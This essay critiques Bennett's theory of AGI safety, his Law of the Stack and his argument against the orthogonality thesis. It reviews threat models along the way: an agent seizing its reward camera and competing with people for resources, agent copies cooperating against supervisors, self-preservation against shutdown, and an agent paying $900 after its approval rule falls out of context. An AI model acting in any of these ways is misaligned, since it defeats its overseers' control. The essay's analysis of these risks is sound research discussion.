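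Even a repaired proof would mostly not affect AIXI's notion of simplicity. Bennett counts facts, whereas AIXI counts the bits in a program. An unlimited vocabulary makes every statement short by his count, but it moves the complexity into the choice of fact. Picking out one fact among sixteen takes four bits, and picking out one fact in the world with 300 states takes 300 bits.

### The argument that AGI will be safer

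Bennett ends *Computational Dualism* by predicting that AGI "will be safer, but more limited, than has been theorised". He gives his reasoning in only a few sentences. Physical embodiment severely restricts what any system can do. Rigorous research on the risks of AGI assumes computational dualism and so, he implies, overlooks these restrictions. Real systems will therefore be less capable than the agents in that research and do less harm.

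The research he cites is *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which considers an agent that has to learn its goal from rewards. In their example, a box displays a number showing how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent's goal might be a high number on the box or a high number in front of the camera, and its experience so far fits both. It can test which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. If the reward matches the number on the paper, the agent has a reason to take control of the camera and to stop anyone from interfering. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would go on to compete with people for energy and other resources, and would win.

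Their argument uses six assumptions.

| Assumption | Does it need AIXI? |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its world at least as well as a person does | No, human level is enough |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts accordingly | No, though AIXI is an extreme case |
| It has no strong initial bias against the idea that its goal is the reward signal itself | No, but for AIXI this depends on the reference machine |
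| It expects a test of the two possible goals to cost little | No, but for AIXI this depends on the reference machine |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | No |
| An advanced agent can probably beat a less than optimal opponent in any game it is possible to win | No |

Leike and Hutter's result matters most for the third and fourth assumptions. An agent would never run the test if it believed that any contact with the camera would bring zero reward forever, but its designers would have to give it that belief. The theorem covers every computable strategy, so other reference machines would make AIXI keep following a harmful strategy for as long as it expected some reward from it. AIXI's dependence on the reference machine therefore makes it harder to predict but does not make it safer.

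Embodiment matters more for the last two assumptions, because an agent with a small vocabulary may have no way to reach the camera. This is Bennett's best objection, although the fifth assumption already applies only to agents with enough possible actions. Cohen treats the assumptions as uncertain. He assigns a probability to each in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* and argues that the overall chance of such a catastrophe is above 35%.

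A better target would have been *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), which reviews arguments that AIXI would seek unlimited power to control its reward. The paper also presents a variant of AIXI that learns from a human mentor. Under a formal assumption, this variant eventually predicts that changing the outside world will not affect its reward, and it then has no incentive to seek power. Since the same framework yields both dangerous and harmless agents, its dualism cannot be the source of the danger.

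### Does a limit on intelligence make AGI safe?

Even if all research on risk relied on AIXI, Bennett's upper bound would not support his prediction, because a machine could fall far short of the bound and still be far more capable than any human. The bound applies to people as well as machines, since both have finite vocabularies. It has no numerical value, and Bennett does not say how far below it people are.

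Even a system of limited ability could be unsafe, because it could do great harm if it controlled a power grid. Many arguments about AI risk also don't rely on AIXI, including those based on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal.

Bennett could point out that his prediction is only comparative. A finite machine will certainly be more limited than an agent that considers every possible program. But this is true of every machine anyone could build, including very dangerous ones.

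Bennett has a stronger reply about self-improvement. If a system's hardware and sensors determine what it can represent, it cannot become arbitrarily capable just by rewriting its own code. It would also need new equipment, which would take time to acquire, and people might notice. However, Bennett's enactivism counts tools as part of the mind, such as the pen and paper someone uses to solve a mathematical problem. By that standard, an AI system extends its mind whenever it gains access to another computer. Cutting off that access would limit the system and perhaps make it safer, but people would have to do it.

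He also observes that more intelligence does not always help. For example, making a person more intelligent would probably not make them a better driver. This is less reassuring for contests such as hacking, where even a small advantage over an opponent can decide the outcome.

### Embedding AIXI in its world

Some researchers who work on AIXI share Bennett's complaint that the agent stands outside its world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game without being part of it. They keep AIXI's preference for simplicity but change what the agent predicts. Their *joint AIXI* treats its own actions as events that follow from the same rules as its observations.

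Wyeth and Hutter prove that even in a trivial world where each observation copies the agent's last action, some sequences of actions prevent the agent from ever learning the pattern reliably. However, an adversary picks the actions in the proof, and the agent might never choose them itself. A standard correction to the agent's probabilities lets it learn any deterministic computable world.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of *reflective AIXI*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2015. It uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle. This lets the agent consider worlds that contain agents like itself. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor apply the same device to Self-AIXI,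 an agent that has to predict its own future behaviour.

An earlier proposal, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in 2012, is closer to Bennett's. In its most extreme form, the agent is just a collection of bits inside the computation that makes up its universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Bennett's formalism is open to the same doubt, since he presents it as true of every conceivable environment.

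*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent placed inside its world still depends on its reference machine. If computational dualism were the reason AIXI has this dependence, embedding the agent should have removed it. The paper's agents form beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so they can treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent cooperates because it expects the copy to do the same.

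Meulemans and colleagues then adapt Leike and Hutter's example to embedded agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. They prove that, for some reference machine and some world, such an agent never settles on the best response, even by the standard of its own beliefs. Agents that plan further and further ahead can avoid this failure, but their behaviour is still optimal only relative to their own beliefs. Removing dualism therefore does not solve the problem of a badly chosen reference machine. Embedding also does not guarantee safety, because copies of an AI system that reasoned this way might cooperate against the people supervising them.

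## The 2025 thesis, the orthogonality dispute and the reception to 2026

Bennett's doctoral thesis starts with the world and tries to explain how agents arise in it, whereas researchers who embed AIXI start with an agent and place it inside a world. The thesis draws on thirteen of his papers and joins his claims about learning, bodies and meaning into one account, which he calls Stack Theory. Most of the thesis is about consciousness, and he calls safety "tangential", but the tenth chapter contains his most direct claims about alignment.

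### Layers and the cosmic ought

A Python program runs on an interpreter, usually written in C, which runs as machine code on a chip. Programmers call this arrangement a stack. Bennett argues that the stack continues below the chip, because the laws of physics determine what the chip does much as the chip determines what the program does. Living things are stacks too, since the behaviour of cells makes up an organ and the behaviour of organs makes up a body. Nobody knows whether there are further layers beneath physics, so he wants a theory that holds wherever the stack ends.

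Bennett also traces the origin of goals to change itself. The philosopher David Hume argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Bennett replies that change favours some things over others, because things that preserve themselves are more likely to remain as the world passes from one state to the next. He calls this the *cosmic ought* and derives all other goals from it. An organism is drawn to what preserves it and avoids what threatens it. From these reactions it learns to recognise their causes, then itself, and eventually to predict how others see it. It must be able to make such predictions to communicate its intentions, which connects this account to Bennett's earlier conditions for shared meaning.

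"Ought" is a misleading name for this process. Smallpox persisted for thousands of years, but few people would say that it ought to have. Bennett concedes that the cosmic ought is normative only in the sense that it discriminates between things, and he treats social norms separately. The cosmic ought is a claim about selection, and something can last without having a goal, as a rock does.

### The Law of the Stack

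According to Bennett, living things learn more efficiently than AI because they adapt at more layers. Training an AI model usually changes only the model, while the software library and the chip beneath it stay the same. In an animal, the cells adapt as well. His Law of the Stack is meant to explain why this matters.

The law depends on how one layer supplies the vocabulary of the next. A policy at layer i permits the statements in its extension, and each of these becomes a single fact at layer i + 1. In symbols,

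vᵢ₊₁ = F(vᵢ, πᵢ)

where v is a layer's vocabulary, π is its policy and F is the conversion from statements to facts. The theorem is that the greater the utility of the task at layer i + 1, the weaker the policy πᵢ must be. (Utility is Bennett's measure of how far the weakest correct policy extends beyond the correct outputs.) His proof has two steps. A vocabulary that contains all the facts of another and some more gives higher utility, and only a weaker policy at the layer below can produce the larger vocabulary.

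The NAND gate shows how delegating control downwards lets the layer above express more statements. If an engineer wants the gate's output to be on, one option is the policy {A, C}, which also requires the first input to be on. Only one statement satisfies it, so the layer above receives one fact and can express two statements, counting the empty one. The policy {C} leaves the inputs open. Its extension is {C}, {A, C} and {B, C}, so the layer above receives three facts and can express six statements.

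However, the proof only compares vocabularies when one contains the other. The policy {A, B} is stricter than {C} and yields just one fact, that both inputs are on and the output is therefore off. If the layer above has to register that the output is off, it needs this fact, which {C} does not provide. A layer's usefulness depends on which facts it passes upward as well as how many.

The theorem also concerns how much a lower layer permits, whereas Bennett's claim about biology concerns how much it changes. A general-purpose chip can run any program that fits in its memory, so in his terms it is a weak constraint, even though it never rewires itself. Bennett cites evidence that living neurons can learn a simulated game from less experience than some AI systems, but the theorem cannot show that adaptation at lower layers is the reason.

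His example from human affairs is the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia in the 1990s. A force called NORDBAT 2 followed Mission Command, a doctrine in which commanders set the objective and junior officers decide how to reach it. Bennett credits this freedom with helping the force prevent massacres. A Dutch force in the same region, which its government micromanaged, failed to adapt and "ended up presiding over a massacre". Two cases are not enough to separate the effect of delegation from other differences between the forces. The example also assumes that the junior officers wanted the mission to succeed, whereas it is uncertain whether an AI system wants what its supervisors want.

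### Cancer and loose constraints

Delegation is also part of Bennett's account of how groups break down. Some biologists regard cancer as a loss of collective identity, in which a cell is cut off from the signals that coordinate its neighbours and reverts to more primitive behaviour. In Bennett's formalism, a group holds together only if at least one policy is correct for every member and for the group as a whole.

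Suppose two cells can each follow policy p or q, and a third can follow q or r. All three can share q. If a change in the layer below rules out q, the first two can still share p, but the third is left with r and breaks away. It may then pursue goals that conflict with theirs, which is Bennett's analogue of cancer.

Hardship can cause such a change, but so can a group that controls its members too tightly. Because weaker policies suit more circumstances, Bennett recommends the loosest constraints that still work. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, Bennett (2024) concludes that control should run from the bottom up, so that a system under strain fails gradually. A later version of the paper applies the idea to combinations of people and AI. Designers would set weak limits on what the parts may do and leave the details to lower layers, while preserving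 the group's identity.

The biology only partly supports this advice. Many cancers develop after mutations disable genes that restrain cell division, so too little control can be as dangerous as too much. Bennett accepts that a human group needs something like an immune system, such as a police force, and recommends a balance between control from above and control from below.

For AI, Bennett's thesis proposes adapting the surrounding institutions as well as the machine. Bennett, a former game designer, also borrows a technique from racing games called rubber banding, which slows the leader and helps those behind so that the race stays close. He suggests measuring how well AI agents in a group keep their identities and applying similar corrections when they drift. But a stable identity does not guarantee good behaviour, since a criminal gang can have one too. He also does not say how to tell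 when control from above is sufficient. This is a serious gap, since a looser policy leaves room for more actions, including harmful ones.

### The claimed refutation of the orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its standard form in 2012. He held that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay that challenges the thesis on other grounds, defines it in much the same words.

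Bennett disputes a stronger claim. In the thesis's opening summary, he promises to refute the "strong" orthogonality thesis, but in the tenth chapter he drops the adjective and defines the orthogonality thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence are independent. He made the same change in a separate paper, attributing this idea to the strong thesis in the first version and to the orthogonality thesis in general in the second, *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* (2025). The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "strong" differently, for the claim that an agent with a strange goal need not be any more complicated than the goal requires.

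The proof in Bennett's thesis reuses his division into software, interpreter and environment, with the body as the interpreter and the engineer who built the system as part of the environment. The argument runs as follows:

1. For any environment, some body succeeds whatever software it runs, because its builder could hard-wire the right behaviour.
2. For any software and environment, some other body makes the software fail.
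3. Intelligence therefore depends on the body.
4. If the software and body are fixed, so is the behaviour, and it succeeds only in some environments and for some goals.
5. Goals therefore depend on the body.
6. Since intelligence depends on the body and the body favours some goals, intelligence is not independent of goals.

The first two premises have trivial exceptions, such as a goal that no behaviour could achieve. More importantly, they are about success rather than intelligence. Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to adapt, but a hard-wired device can succeed in one environment without adapting to anything. The fourth and fifth steps confuse achieving a goal with having one, since a chess player who loses every game may still want to win.

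The last step would fail even if the others were sound, because two things can each depend on a third without depending on each other. For example, the number of heads in two coin tosses depends on both tosses, but neither toss depends on the other.

Bostrom's claim is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so a link between the two would not refute it either. To refute it, Bennett would have to show that highly intelligent agents could not have a wide range of goals. His first premise supports the opposite conclusion, since it implies that for almost any goal, someone could build a body that achieves it. He also writes that every body can be optimal for a suitably chosen goal.

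A narrower version of his argument is sound. A particular machine cannot have just any goal, because its vocabulary limits what it can represent. A thermostat, for example, cannot have the goal of winning at chess. Bostrom could accept this and reply that a different machine could have that goal.

Bennett's ideas might work better as objections to claims about probability. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, warns that people worried about AI sometimes defend the modest claim that intelligent agents with harmful goals are possible, then write as if they had shown that such agents are likely. Bodies, training and selection affect which goals are common. But estimating how common harmful goals will be requires evidence about the systems people build, which Bennett's proof doesn't provide.

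### Would a drive to persist make machines safer?

Even if bodies and selection rule out many goals, the remaining goals may not be good for people. Natural selection has produced parasites such as tapeworms as well as dogs. Companies also select among AI systems by keeping the ones customers will pay for, which favours useful systems but can also favour flattering ones.

A tendency to persist is part of the usual case for AI risk. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then no longer pursue that goal, so researchers call self-preservation an *instrumental* goal. An agent that valued survival only as a means would accept shutdown whenever shutdown served its goal better. An agent whose most basic drive was survival, as Bennett's account suggests is true of living things, would have a reason to resist even then. Bennett regards robots that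 maintain and repair their own bodies as a promising route to more adaptable machines, but such robots might acquire this drive by design.

The cosmic ought describes what tends to remain after a long process of selection. A new machine may exist only because engineers built it, so it will not necessarily act to preserve itself. Bennett's account therefore strengthens the usual worry only about machines that selection or design has equipped to preserve themselves, though it does not show that other machines are safe.

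### Responses to the work

Bennett reports that the university accepted the thesis without corrections. He quotes two anonymous examiners, one who called it "a substantial and original contribution" and one who praised its treatment of weakness as a principle of learning. Neither mentions alignment in the passages he quotes. His papers on causality and computational dualism won awards at conferences on artificial general intelligence in 2023 and 2024. He says reactions "varied wildly" when he presented his results against simplicity. Some readers have examined the mathematics closely, including Nora Belrose, who found the counting error in his 2023 proof.

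Other responses concern consciousness. Chris Fields, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues objected in 2025 that Bennett's formalism did not locate the experience of controlling one's attention at any boundary, inside or outside the system. Bennett replies in the thesis that this experience belongs to an organism's predictions of how others see it. He argues that these predictions form the boundary because only the information in them is available for reasoning and speech. A June 2025 discussion of the thesis on the technology forum Hacker News drew 63 comments. One commenter, who did not have time to read the whole dissertation, instead summarised the stages of consciousness in a related paper, which run from rocks to cats and beyond.

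Published responses to Bennett's alignment claims are much harder to find. His argument against the orthogonality thesis seems to have attracted little attention, and the proof has had little public testing so far. Cooper's essay appeared three years before the argument, so it is not a response to it.

### Safety constraints that arrive too late

In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) study systems that combine a language model with stored memory and tools. The model retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding software must supply the agent's role, goals and safety rules each time. An agent may be able to state every rule when asked but still be missing one when it acts.

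Suppose an office agent has the goal of paying invoices and a rule to ask before spending more than $500. At the first step, the rule is in the model's input. At the second, a long invoice pushes the rule out of the input and brings in the goal. At the third, the agent pays $900 without asking. The goal and the rule were each in the input at some point during the three steps, but never at the same time.

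Perrier and Bennett propose two scores to detect this. The weak score is the share of time windows in which each ingredient is present at some step, and the strong score is the share in which all are present at the same step. The three steps above count toward the weak score but not the strong one. The distinction rests on a standard result in logic that two things can each happen at some time without happening at the same time.

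Even the strong score can miss the danger, because it counts a window as a success if everything is present at any one step. An agent could have both the goal and the rule at the first step and still make the payment at the third, after the rule has gone. Perrier and Bennett's definitions allow single-step windows, and placing one at each moment of action would solve this problem. A model can also ignore a rule that is present, as they acknowledge. They report no experiments and leave it to future work to test whether the scores predict safe behaviour.

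The proposal does not depend on Bennett's theorem about weak policies or on his argument about orthogonality. It also differs in emphasis from the thesis, which warns against too much control from above. Perrier and Bennett argue that prompts alone cannot ensure that safety rules are present when needed, and that developers will usually have to design the system's architecture to ensure it. The two positions are compatible if designers impose few constraints but enforce them whenever the agent acts.
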